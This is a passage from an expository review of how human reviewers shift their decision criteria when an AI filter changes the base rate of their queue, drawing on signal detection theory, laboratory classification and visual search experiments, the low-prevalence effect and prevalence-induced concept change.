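*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models overlap as the result of a person and an AI system drawing on a common pool of information. Its overlap coefficient is the fraction of the AI system's information that is redundant given what the person knows. The coefficient runs from zero to one, and Amin and colleagues regard the values in between as the realistic ones. If the system keeps drawing on the same accessible sources, the coefficient stays roughly constant as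 the system improves. In this model, a more accurate filter for mammograms would not necessarily be more independent of the reviewer.

Amin and colleagues also study what they call correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI recommendation as independent although it rests partly on evidence they already have. In their model, this can make an informative recommendation harmful. The reviewer who called all 1,655 cases positive made the same mistake with a filter. Amin and colleagues' results concern people who see a recommendation. A reviewer who knows nothing about the filter has no recommendation to overweight, but could still make the equivalent error by responding to the queue's base rate alone.

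An organisation can estimate the overlap by having the filter and its reviewers judge the same cases separately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the covariance between human and AI errors, which is positive when the two are wrong together more often than independence would predict. To set a criterion, the organisation has to compare errors separately among positives and among negatives, because a class that is hard for both the filter and the reviewers would otherwise look like shared evidence. In the example, the filter discards 15.9% of the positives and a reviewer with a criterion of 0.34 misses 25.5% of them. The two would both reject about 4% of the positives if their judgements were independent, and 8.6% at r = 0.5.

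### Laboratory benchmarks

Experimenters usually change the base rate by random sampling. Pesenti and colleagues, for example, asked people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. A deferral algorithm had passed on all the images, and the researchers kept a pool of 135 for each class. One group saw equal numbers of both classes. The other groups saw 90% one class and 10% the other, drawn from the same two pools.

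This design isolates the base rate well because a typical smooth galaxy was equally hard to classify in every group, so the independent-filter formula gives the right benchmark. A real filter that produced a 90% majority would also have changed which smooth and non-smooth images people saw, and the correct shift in criterion could have been much smaller.

Bartlett and McCarley's experiments also used a decision aid whose evidence was separate from the reviewer's. People judged whether images contained more orange or more blue dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. A computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots, so within each class its errors were unrelated to how an image looked. People moved their criteria about half as far as they should have, to around −0.54 and 0.60 after the aid's two possible answers, when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19.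 This under-shift was real because the evidence was separate. If the aid had examined the same dots, the best values would have been closer to zero and the shortfall smaller.

The difference matters when someone applies laboratory results to a workplace. At r = 0.5 in the table, the best shift is 60% of what the independent formula gives, and at r = 0.8 it is 29%. A reviewer who shifts too little by laboratory standards might therefore be close to the best criterion for a real queue, or even past it. The shift of −0.51 calculated for the Spanish mammography trial is probably too large, because its AI system and radiologists read the same images.

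### Checking whether reviewers have moved

Measured c can change after an organisation installs a filter even if its reviewers keep the same criterion. To check for this, the organisation can run the filter on cases that reviewers judged before it was installed, then calculate their hit and false-alarm rates from only the cases it would have passed. In the shared-evidence example, this gives 0.885 and 0.57, the same rates as in the new queue, so the apparent shift disappears. The check requires reliable information on which cases were positive, including those that reviewers called negative, and it assumes that the incoming cases have not changed since the filter was installed.

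In a stronger test, reviewers read the same cases in both settings, as researchers have done with mammograms. The organisation picks cases that the filter would pass and mixes a few into both an unfiltered and a filtered queue. If reviewers call more of the true positives and more of the true negatives positive in the filtered queue, they have become more lenient. The added cases should be too few to change either base rate noticeably, and the gap between readings should be long enough that reviewers do not recognise them. Reviewers should also get the same information about the software in both settings, because knowing that a program has flagged an image may change how they judge it, whatever the base rate.

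## How far people move their criterion in classification experiments

Laboratory experiments that change only the base rate show how far people move their criterion, and the independent-filter formula gives the right benchmark for these experiments. In most of the experiments below, the experimenters told participants the base rate, so slow learning cannot explain a small shift.

### Two experiments with the same change in odds

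Forster, Stephani and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas*, asked people whether they had felt a faint electrical pulse on a finger. They set the pulse strength so that each person would notice it about 60% of the time. They told participants, accurately, that the chance of a pulse was either 25% or 75%. In a first group of 43 people, each announcement covered the next 12 trials. In a second group of 39, a coloured circle showed the probability before every trial. Participants saw their percentage of correct answers after every 12 or 30 trials, but did not learn whether any single answer was right.

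In both groups, the criterion was 0.21 lower when a pulse was likely than when it was unlikely. The hit rate rose by 7 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, and the false-alarm rate rose by 6 and 3 points, respectively. The change in d′ was close to zero.

Raising the probability of a pulse from 25% to 75% multiplies its odds by nine, so ln β should fall by ln 9, or 2.20. Forster and colleagues report the change in d′ but not its level. Their average hit rates and the changes above imply a d′ of roughly 1.2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The best criterion shifts are then about 1.9 and 1.5, and participants shifted by 11% and 14% of those amounts. These estimates of d′ are rough, but even if d′ were 2, participants would have shifted by only 19% of the best amount.

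Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, used the same odds and found much larger shifts. Their 319 online participants saw two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and chose the side with more. On some trials they read a message that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In other parts of the experiment both sides were equally likely, but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The message appeared either before or after the dots, and participants got no feedback on individual answers.

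The two sides take the place of positive and negative cases here. Switching from a message that favours the left to one that favours the right changes the odds, or the ratio of rewards, ninefold, so the best change in ln β is 2.20 in every row of the table.

| Experiment | d′ | Observed change in c | Best change in c | Share of the optimal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, probability stated for 12 trials | about 1.2 | 0.21 | about 1.9 | 11% |
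| Touch, probability stated on every trial | about 1.5 | 0.21 | about 1.5 | 14% |
| Dots, likelihood stated before the dots | 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.55 | 73% |
| Dots, likelihood stated after the dots | 1.2 | 1.42 | 1.86 | 76% |
| Dots, rewards stated before the dots | 1.6 | 0.42 | 1.36 | 31% |
| Dots, rewards stated after the dots | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 36% |

The figures for the dots add up the median criteria for the two directions, and the values of d′ are calculated from the best criteria that Zheng and colleagues report. A ratio of medians only approximates a typical person's result, but the gap between likelihoods and rewards is too large for the approximation to matter.

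Zheng and colleagues also overstated the odds, because they wanted enough trials on which the message was wrong. They announced that the favoured side would be correct on 75% of trials, but it was correct on 66%. The best shift for 66% is 60% as large as the one for 75%, so participants went 20% to 25% too far for the true frequency. Their criteria were the same in the first and second halves of the experiment, so they seem to have relied on the announcement and learned little from the dots. If an organisation announces a queue's base rate, reviewers without feedback will probably follow the figure even if it is wrong.

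### Reporting a sensation or guessing the answer

Participants in both experiments knew the odds, yet the shares differ about sixfold. A likely reason is that the experiments asked different questions. Forster and colleagues asked whether participants had perceived a pulse, and someone who felt nothing could truthfully answer no, however likely a pulse was. Zheng and colleagues' participants had to name a side even when they had no idea, so the stated odds were an obvious help. Frequent reminders do not explain the difference, because the second touch group also saw the probability before every trial.

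The accuracy of the touch participants supports this reading. When a pulse was 75% likely, they reported about 60% of the pulses on average. That made them right on at most about 70% of those trials, when they could have been right on 75% if they had ignored what they felt and always answered yes. People trying to be right as often as possible would probably have noticed this, since they regularly saw their score. But the touch participants earned a fixed hourly wage, so a better score brought them no extra money, while Zheng and colleagues paid a bonus for points.

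Some of the small shift may have come from a habit of repeating the last answer. Participants in both touch groups tended to give the same answer twice in a row. Over 12 trials with frequent pulses, this habit adds positive answers even if participants ignore the base rate. However, the stated probability still had an effect after Forster and colleagues accounted for the previous answer.

The wording of the question could affect reviewers in the same way. A reviewer asked "Do you see a tumour?" reports what is visible, while one asked "Should this patient have another test?" makes a decision in which the base rate clearly matters. No experiment here compares the two wordings directly, and the touch and dot experiments differ in many ways besides wording.

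### Base rates and payoffs with trained observers

Older classification experiments gave people feedback and many practice trials. Maddox (2002), in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization*, reviewed a series of them and concluded that people's criteria are nearly optimal when base rates are unequal but fall short when payoffs are unequal, even when both call for the same criterion. The dot experiment found the same ordering without feedback. People made about three quarters of the optimal shift when likelihoods changed and about a third when rewards changed.

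*You shall not pass* reports a compatible result from a task closer to a reviewer's job. People compared faces to detect fake IDs, and the researchers varied the proportion of fakes. As fakes became rarer, the criterion shifted steadily toward accepting IDs, so people missed a larger share of the fakes, while d′ stayed about the same.

If only the base rate of a reviewer's queue has changed, the reviewer may therefore come fairly close to the best criterion. If the consequences of each call have also changed, for example because a positive call now leads to an invasive test, the reviewer will probably adjust too little to the new consequences. Any explanation of under-shift has to account for this difference.

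### Too little to gain

The total loss calculated earlier changes little near the best criterion, so a person who has already moved halfway has little reason to continue. The following table applies this to a base rate of 75% when both errors are equally bad. It also gives the criterion at which people would call exactly 75% of the cases positive, which matters for the next explanation. All criteria are distances from zero in the lenient direction.

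| d′ | Best distance | Accuracy at c = 0 | Accuracy halfway | Accuracy at the best criterion | Distance that gives 75% positive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 77.7% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 84.1% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 0.28 |

At d′ = 2, the second half of the shift adds about one correct answer per 135 cases. The number of correct answers varies by about four over that many cases by chance, so a person would need a very long run of feedback to notice the gain.

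The flat part of the payoff curve matters most if people find their criterion by trial and error. Busemeyer and Myung modelled this process as hill climbing, in which people adjust a cutoff and use the resulting payoffs to refine it. Such a learner moves the cutoff quickly at first, then stalls where the curve is flat. The model predicts that people will move a larger share of the way to the optimal cutoff when errors carry larger penalties, when feedback lasts longer and when the payoff curve is steeper.

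In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) had participants look for a faint pattern that appeared on the left or the right. They varied the probability and the reward for each side, and set the contrast for a d′ of 0.5 or 1. The slope of the expected-gain curve at the neutral criterion predicted where people put their criteria, and it predicted them better when the researchers calculated it from each person's own valuation of money and chances. Ackermann and Landy concluded that people adjust their criterion according to how much they estimate they will gain by leaving the neutral point, without working out where the best criterion lies.

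The dot experiment is a problem for this account. Let A be the share of correct answers when the favoured side is correct, and B the share when the other side is. With three-to-one odds and one point per correct answer, the expected score is 0.75A + 0.25B. With equal odds and three-to-one rewards, it is 1.5A + 0.5B, which is twice as much at every criterion. The curve of expected score against criterion is therefore twice as steep for rewards, so participants should have moved at least as far for rewards as for likelihoods, but they moved less than half as far. Hill climbing also can't explain why anyone under-shifted in that experiment, since participants got no feedback on what each answer had earned.

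### Matching the base rate

People might instead try to make their share of positive calls equal the base rate, a strategy called probability matching. Thomas and Legge discussed it as a basis for detection decisions in 1970, and Healy and Kubovy connected it with under-shift in 1981, using a numerical version of the detection task. A reviewer who knows that three quarters of the cases are positive may find it natural to call about three quarters of them positive.

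The best criterion usually requires calling a more extreme share of cases positive than matching does. At a base rate of 75%, it means calling 89% of cases positive when d′ = 1 and 79% when d′ = 2, while matchers would call 75% positive. Matching therefore predicts that people shift their criterion too little, and that the shortfall is larger when the evidence is weaker. Matchers would make 44% of the best shift at d′ = 1, 65% at d′ = 2 and 77% at d′ = 3.

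Neither recent experiment fits this pattern of matching. At the d′ of the dot experiment, matching the announced odds would put the criterion 0.42 to 0.45 from neutral, but the medians were 0.55 to 0.75 from neutral. The touch participants fell short of matching, reporting a pulse on only about half of the trials when one was 75% likely. Matching also doesn't explain why people moved their criterion in response to rewards, which leave the base rate unchanged. Some individuals may still match, especially if they can keep count of their own answers.

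### The wish to be right

When rewards are unequal, a person who wants both to earn points and to be accurate has to trade one against the other. At d′ = 1.5 with three-to-one rewards, moving from the neutral criterion to the one that earns the most points raises the expected score by about 7% but lowers the share of correct answers from 77% to 72%. A compromise lies somewhere between these two criteria. When only the base rate changes, there is no conflict, because the criterion that earns the most points is also the most accurate.

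This explanation accounts for the difference between likelihoods and rewards, which the flat cost curve does not. It fits Maddox's conclusion about trained observers particularly well. It cannot explain why the dot participants stopped at about three quarters of the shift for likelihoods, since shifting further would have made them more accurate under the odds they were given.

In screening, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is usually much stricter than the best one, so a reviewer who dislikes being wrong will be too strict.

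### Compressed probabilities

People may also treat rare events as less rare, and common ones as less common, than they are. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, drew attention to very similar distortions of probability in perception, movement and reasoning. The linear-in-log-odds formula describes them:

ln[p̂ / (1 − p̂)] = γ × ln[p / (1 − p)] + k

Here p is the true probability and p̂ is the value a person acts on. The slope γ measures compression, and as it approaches zero, p̂ becomes nearly the same for every p. The constant k shifts every estimate in the same direction. When γ = 1 and k = 0, p̂ equals p.

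If a person uses the rule for the best β correctly but puts in p̂ instead of p, a change in the base rate moves ln β by γ times the correct amount, because k cancels out of the difference. The share of the optimal shift is then γ, regardless of d′ and the two base rates. Experimenters could test this prediction by varying d′, since under matching the share should rise with d′.

In the main example, the strong filter raises the base rate from 1% to 8.8%. With γ = 0.75, close to the share for likelihoods in the dot experiment, and k = 0, a person would treat these rates as 3.1% and 14.7%. To that person, the odds would seem to rise 5.4-fold instead of 9.5-fold. They would shift their criterion too little, but would still be too lenient in the filtered queue, though less so than before filtering.

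*The bounded rationality of probability distortion* attributes the compression to an internal log-odds scale with a limited range. If so, γ may vary between settings, and a value measured at base rates between 25% and 75% may not apply to screening, where base rates are often below 1%.

Ackermann and Landy tested the idea for each participant individually. In a separate task, participants chose between lottery tickets with different chances and prizes of up to $50. The researchers used these choices to estimate how each person weighted probabilities and money, then calculated the best criterion for someone with those weights. The participants' actual criteria were not close to it, so distorted weighting of probabilities and values may contribute to under-shift but does not seem to fully explain it.

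Typical values from gambling studies also predict the wrong ordering. Ackermann and Landy took 0.5 as a reasonable starting value for γ and 0.65 for the corresponding exponent on money. A person with these values should make half of the full shift for base rates and 65% of it for rewards. But people in the dot experiment shifted much further for base rates than for rewards.

### Misjudging one's own evidence

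The best criterion is ln β divided by d′, so people also need to know how good their evidence is. Someone who overestimates their d′ will think the base rate matters less than it does, and will make only a fraction of the optimal shift, equal to the true d′ divided by the believed one. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 who believes it is 2 will make 75% of the optimal shift.

Overestimating d′ could explain the dot experiment's result for likelihoods, but not for rewards. A share of a third would require participants to believe their d′ was three times its true value, and they saw the same dots in both conditions. Participants in the touch experiment would have to believe their d′ was seven to nine times its true value, which is hardly credible for people trying to feel pulses at the limit of perception.

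Zheng and colleagues also asked participants to report high confidence when they were at least 75% sure, which requires evidence as strong as that needed to override three-to-one odds. The median cutoffs for high confidence were 0.73 on one side and −0.82 on the other, while the best values were 2.00 and −2.21. Participants therefore appeared to be far too confident.

The best values are so extreme, however, because they were calculated from a d′ of only about 0.5, measured at the confidence cutoffs. In the likelihood conditions, d′ for the same kind of dots was 1.2 to 1.4. With a d′ that high, the best cutoff would be 0.8 to 0.9, and participants would have been only slightly overconfident. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that participants greatly misjudged d′.

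### Could the under-shift be an artefact?

A critic might blame the shortfall on the assumption of equal standard deviations. For normal distributions, the objection fails. If the standard deviation for positives is σ times that for negatives, the true logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is

[z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2 − ln σ

The extra term is the same wherever the cutoff lies, so it cancels when a researcher calculates the change in ln β between conditions. The share of the optimal shift is then correct even though c and d′ are wrong, provided the researcher uses the hit and false-alarm rates from each condition.

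Distributions that are not normal, as in the proposal by Maloney and Thomas mentioned earlier, distort the estimate more. Suppose the evidence follows two Laplace distributions whose peaks are one standard deviation apart, and a person uses exactly the best cutoffs for base rates of 25% and 75%. The standard formulas would put this person's shift at only 51% of the optimal shift. With peaks two standard deviations apart, the figure would be 69%. A milder departure from normality could therefore explain the whole shortfall in the dot experiment's likelihood conditions.

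It could not explain the shortfall with rewards, because the same dots should give the same kind of evidence. It is also unlikely to explain shares as low as 11% to 14%. Experimenters can largely avoid the difficulty by drawing visible quantities, such as numbers or the angles of shapes, from normal distributions they choose.

An unsteady criterion can also make people appear to shift too little. Norton and colleagues had people classify tilted ellipses from two categories that stayed the same throughout each block. Even after prolonged training, participants kept adjusting their criteria in response to recent examples. If a criterion varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of s, the measured change in ln β shrinks by a factor of 1 + s². At s = 0.5, a person whose average criterion was exactly where a steady criterion should be would appear to have made only 80% of the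 shift. Zheng and colleagues estimated this variation and found similar amounts in all their conditions, so it does not explain why people moved their criterion less for rewards.

Small shifts must have been common in the touch experiment, because individual shifts varied too little for the moderate average to have come only from some people shifting fully while others did not shift at all. If a ninth of the first group had made the full shift of 1.9 and the rest none, the average would have been 0.21, but the standard deviation would have been about 0.6. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.3.

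People differ in how they distort probabilities. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency*, 22 people reported the relative frequencies they saw in a series of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. If reviewers vary in the same way, a correction based on the average under-shift would push some of them past the best criterion.

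## What happens when positives become rare in visual search

A reviewer who has to search an image can miss a positive case without looking at the suspicious part. This kind of error was unlikely in the previous section's classification tasks, because people only had to notice a pulse or compare two patches of dots. Psychologists study such misses with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon, among other objects and answer "yes" if they find one and "no" if they don't. Displays that contain a target are the positive cases.

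When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, measured it in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Cancer in routine mammography is about a third as common as targets were in that last condition.

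The false-alarm rate was only about 0.03%, too low to estimate d′ or c reliably. The experiment therefore could not show whether people had become stricter or had become worse at telling targets from other objects.

### Fewer hits and fewer false alarms

In 2007 Wolfe's group used a harder task, with simulated X-ray images of luggage, and compared a base rate of 50% with one of 2%. People now made enough false alarms for a signal detection analysis. They became stricter about reporting a target at the low base rate. Misses rose sharply and false alarms fell, while d′ did not change significantly.

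Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern with an easier task. Ten people looked for a tool among pictures of 3 to 18 objects. Before every 200 displays, they saw a notice saying whether targets would be frequent, and they got no feedback on their answers. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the group's average error rates.

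| Displays with a target | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

d′ stayed steady partly by luck. The ten people together made only about seven, four and six false alarms at the three base rates, so one or two more would have changed the estimates noticeably.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a base rate of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. On average, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at the lower base rate (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ did not change reliably. These standard deviations measure the spread among participants, not the spread of the evidence, so the result can't show how much of the optimal shift participants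 made.

The criterion shifted more when the two base rates were further apart and when people got feedback after every answer. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reverses. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices in how far their criterion shifted. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions for inclusion.

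Few laboratory experiments use base rates below 1%, because at such rates it takes thousands of displays to produce a handful of targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from the smartphone game *Airport Scanner* and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. It also notes that architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A filter could make one type of positive this rare while hardly changing the overall base rate if, for example, it catches most weapons of one kind and few of another.

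### When almost every display contains a target

Perhaps people give a frequent answer too quickly. When nearly every display calls for a "no", they may get into a rhythm and press the key before they have finished looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this idea by putting targets in 98% of displays. The frequent answer is then "yes", so if the idea is right, "yes" answers should become fast and careless.

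About two dozen people looked for weapons in simulated luggage, according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware, ophthalmology is teaching us how to become better searchers*. They made more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a weapon than when 50% did, so their criterion was more lenient at the higher rate. But their "yes" answers were no faster, and their rare "no" answers were much slower.

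A change in the criterion c alone does not explain these response times either. If people decide faster when the evidence is further from the cutoff, a more lenient criterion should speed up "yes" answers and slow down "no" answers, but only the "no" answers changed. At low base rates, "no" answers become faster, while the time people take to say "yes" to a target stays about the same. Something other than the criterion must control how long people search before they give up.

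If reviewers answer "no" more slowly after a filter clears likely negatives, the filter will save less time than the drop in the number of cases suggests. But a base rate of 98% is far above that of any screening queue, so the slowdown in screening is probably smaller.

### The two-threshold model

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people search with two separate thresholds. One is a criterion for judging each item. The other, the quitting threshold, sets how long a search continues without success. A search then runs as follows:

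1. The searcher looks at one item and compares the evidence from it with the item criterion.
2. If the evidence is strong enough, the searcher says "yes" and the search ends.
3. If it is not, the searcher rejects the item and either moves on to another one or, once the search has reached the quitting threshold, says "no".

When targets become rare, the searcher demands more evidence before calling an item a target and gives up sooner. When targets become very common, the reverse happens. The time to say "yes" changes little because it depends mainly on how soon the searcher looks at the target. The time to say "no" depends on the threshold for quitting the search, which explains why only this time responds strongly to the base rate. In a second experiment, in which the base rate varied gradually, the criterion (c) and the time for "no" answers followed the base rate, while sensitivity (d′)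 and the time for "yes" answers did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that the results do not support models in which the base rate changes only an overall criterion.

This example uses invented numbers to show how each threshold affects errors. Every display has 20 items. At first, the searcher inspects all 20 before saying "no", recognises 90% of the targets inspected and mistakes 0.5% of the other items for targets. With a stricter item criterion, these rates fall to 78% and 0.1%. With a lower quitting threshold, the searcher stops after 18 items.

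| Change | Misses | False alarms | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9.5% | 2.64 | −0.01 |
| Stricter item criterion only | 22% | 2.0% | 2.84 | 0.64 |
| Earlier quitting only | 17% | 8.6% | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| Both | 29% | 1.8% | 2.64 | 0.78 |

A stricter item criterion alone produces the right errors, with more misses and fewer false alarms, but "no" answers stay as slow as before. Quitting earlier makes them faster but lowers d′, because searchers get no evidence from targets they never look at. With both changes, "no" answers are faster, misses rise, false alarms fall, and d′ happens to end at exactly its original value.

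The exact match depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that d′ can stay stable even when the reviewer searches less thoroughly. A manager who saw only the error rates in the last row might conclude that the reviewer should require less evidence before reporting a target, but this change would not recover targets among the two items that the reviewer no longer inspects.

Eye-movement recordings support the idea of a separate quitting threshold. As targets become rarer, searchers look directly at fewer objects in each display, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-rayed baggage.

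Quitting sooner when targets are rare is partly sensible. Suppose a searcher has inspected 12 of 18 items without finding a target and would have recognised one. The chance that a target is among the last six items is 25% if half of all displays contain one, but about 0.7% if only 2% do. Whether it is worth searching further depends on the harm of a miss compared with the value of the searcher's time, which the formula for the best criterion does not include.

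The two-threshold model probably needs a third decision, because it assumes that an unsuccessful search always ends in a "no". In the first experiment of *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen one, press a button to report one anyway. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Some false alarms at high base rates therefore seem to be guesses after an unsuccessful search.

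### The dispute over hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often noticed the rare targets but pressed the "no" key before they could stop themselves. They gave a second group of ten people the same task with an extra key that reversed the answer to the previous display.

| Displays with a target | Misses without the extra key | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
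|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group made about as many misses as the first. After corrections, the differences between base rates were no longer statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers. People in the first group also seemed to know about some of their mistakes. They slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the miss.

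The data support a weaker conclusion than Fleck and Mitroff's. Misses after corrections still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of ten is too small to dismiss that increase as chance. The group's false-alarm rate also fell from 0.80% to 0.03%, which suggests that they too had become stricter. The extra key clearly removed many slips, which accounted for about 17 of the 27 percentage points of misses at the lowest base rate.

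Using more answer keys can prevent similar slips. In one simple task with two answers, people pressed the same key on nearly every trial and sometimes hit it when they meant to press the other. With four answers, the frequent presses were spread over three keys, and no single key became as automatic.

In harder searches, such as the 2007 baggage experiments, people still missed many rare targets even when Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets". Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalties may have distracted people from the search, encouraged them to start it later or failed to slow them enough. But when other researchers later made people slow down and also let them correct their errors, low base rates still produced extra misses.

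The two sets of results are compatible. A hammer among toys and birds is easy to recognise once seen, so most errors are accidental key presses or unfinished searches. In an X-ray image, a searcher may look straight at a knife lying edge-on and take it for something harmless. An undo key does not help a searcher who does not notice the mistake. It may be well worth having for a reviewer who sorts simple images quickly, and it is easy to add.

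### Newly trained airport screeners

Most of these searchers were volunteers who had never worked as baggage screeners. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained airport security officers. They searched several sets of simulated bags. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets and the last, and common in the fourth, as Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

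When banned objects were common, the officers used a more lenient criterion and found a larger share of them. Their training had not prevented the low-prevalence effect. Part of the improvement lasted into the final set, where banned objects were rare again.

The comparison is less controlled than a laboratory one, and feedback and practice may explain some of the difference. The officers got feedback in the fourth set but not in the sets around it, where positives were scarce, and they had already practised on three sets by then. Still, the result agrees with other findings. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when they become rare.

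### An under-shift that still causes too many misses

As described in the previous section, people usually move their criterion too little. In visual search they seem to move it too far, because missing 30% of weapons is unacceptable for a screener. These findings don't conflict once we distinguish how far the criterion moves from where it ends up.

In Fleck and Mitroff's first group, lowering the base rate from 50% to 2% divided the odds of a target by 49, so the optimal increase in ln β was 3.89. The observed increase was 2.93 (from 2.20 to 5.12), or 75% of the optimal shift. Measured against the change in base rate, the low-prevalence effect in this group was therefore an under-shift. False alarms were so few that the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%, but it looks similar to the share for stated likelihoods in the dot experiment.

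That share does not depend on the costs of the two errors, but the best final criterion does. The next table shows the results of applying four criteria to 1,000 displays, 20 of which contain a target. The first two rows use the observed error rates, and the last two use rates calculated for a d′ of 3.73.

| Criterion used at a base rate of 2% | Misses | False alarms | Loss if both errors cost 1 | Loss if a miss costs 50 |
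|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at 50% (c = 0.59) | 2.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 107 |
| Observed at 2% (c = 1.37) | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 311 |
| Best for equal costs (c = 1.04) | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 206 |
| Best if a miss costs 50 (c = −0.01) | 0.6 | 31 | 31 | 61 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, becoming stricter helped because it reduced the number of errors by about a quarter, but if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the same shift nearly tripled the loss. Wolfe and colleagues raise this point about airport screening, where fewer false alarms do little to make up for more misses because a miss is far worse.

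The group started too strict, so it ended too strict under either set of costs, even though it moved too little. When half of the displays contain a target, the best criterion is 0 if both errors cost the same and about −1.05 if a miss costs 50. The group's criterion was 0.59, even though Fleck and Mitroff had told people to treat the task like airport security and make sure they missed no "dangerous" items. Slips and unfinished searches raise the measured criterion just as real reluctance to say "yes" does, so the figure does not mean that people were ignoring these instructions.

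The last row of the table is optimistic for a real search. Reviewers who stop looking too early would have to spend more time on each image, as well as accept weaker evidence, to match its results.

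## Without feedback the criterion can move the wrong way

In most of the experiments described so far, people either knew the base rate or learned after each answer whether it was right. Reviewers of a filtered queue often have neither. Organisations need reviewers because they can't immediately tell which calls are correct, and an update to the filter can change the base rate overnight without announcement. Under these conditions, people sometimes become more lenient as positives become rarer and stricter as positives become more common, which is the opposite of what the formula for the best criterion requires.

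### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue and got no feedback. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the spectrum. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from the 351st dot onwards.

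The group with a stable mix judged the dots the same way at the end as at the start. The group that saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call dots from the middle of the spectrum blue, including some it had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change".

The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect, but it persisted when they told people beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% in a single step. It also persisted when they asked people to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. Judging by the coefficients of their statistical model, the money weakened the effect somewhat, but the request for consistency alone did not.

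In another version, with 22 participants, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. People became stricter and rejected some dots they had earlier called blue. A filter that clears likely negatives also makes positives more common, so it could make its reviewers stricter when they should become more lenient.

The effect extended beyond colours. Forty-eight people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and they called more of the ambiguous faces a threat once clearly threatening ones became rare. In the version closest to a moderator's job, participants played members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

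Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because they saw no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal unacceptable. Calling the shift an error therefore requires an argument. If a person sees a colour clearly and only has to apply a fixed definition of blue, the base rate is irrelevant and the cutoff should not move. If the evidence is uncertain, as in an X-ray, the cutoff should become stricter as positives become rarer. A more lenient cutoff makes sense only for concepts that are meant to be relative, such as ripeness in bananas, which Levari and colleagues contrast with tumours and felonies.

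### The same task with and without feedback

These results seemed to contradict the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback determined which way the criterion moved. They recruited 60 people online for the dot task and analysed data from 51, excluding those who had too few usable answers or gave the same answer to every dot.

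Each participant did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the spectrum, but only 10% of the next 400 did. Participants knew that some series might contain many blue dots and others only a few, but not when the mix would change.

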